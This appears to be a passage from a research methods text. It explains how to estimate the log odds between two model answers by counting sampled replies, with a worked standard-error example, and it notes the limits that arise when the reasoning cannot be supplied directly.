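When log-probabilities are unavailable, one can still estimate the log odds of two answers by sampling replies and counting them. If the answers appear n₁ and n₂ times, the standard error of the log odds is about √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). For example, if 200 replies after one piece of reasoning contain San José 160 times and Cartago 20 times, the log odds are 2.08 with a standard error of 0.24. That is precise enough to detect a change of 2 nats but not one of 0.2. If Cartago never appears, the estimate is undefined, and the sample supports only a lower limit on the log odds.

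Counting also requires holding the reasoning fixed while sampling the answer. If the service hides the reasoning or does not let researchers supply it, they can paste a text into the question and ask for an answer. The result measures how the model responds to a text from someone else, which may differ from how it uses its own reasoning.
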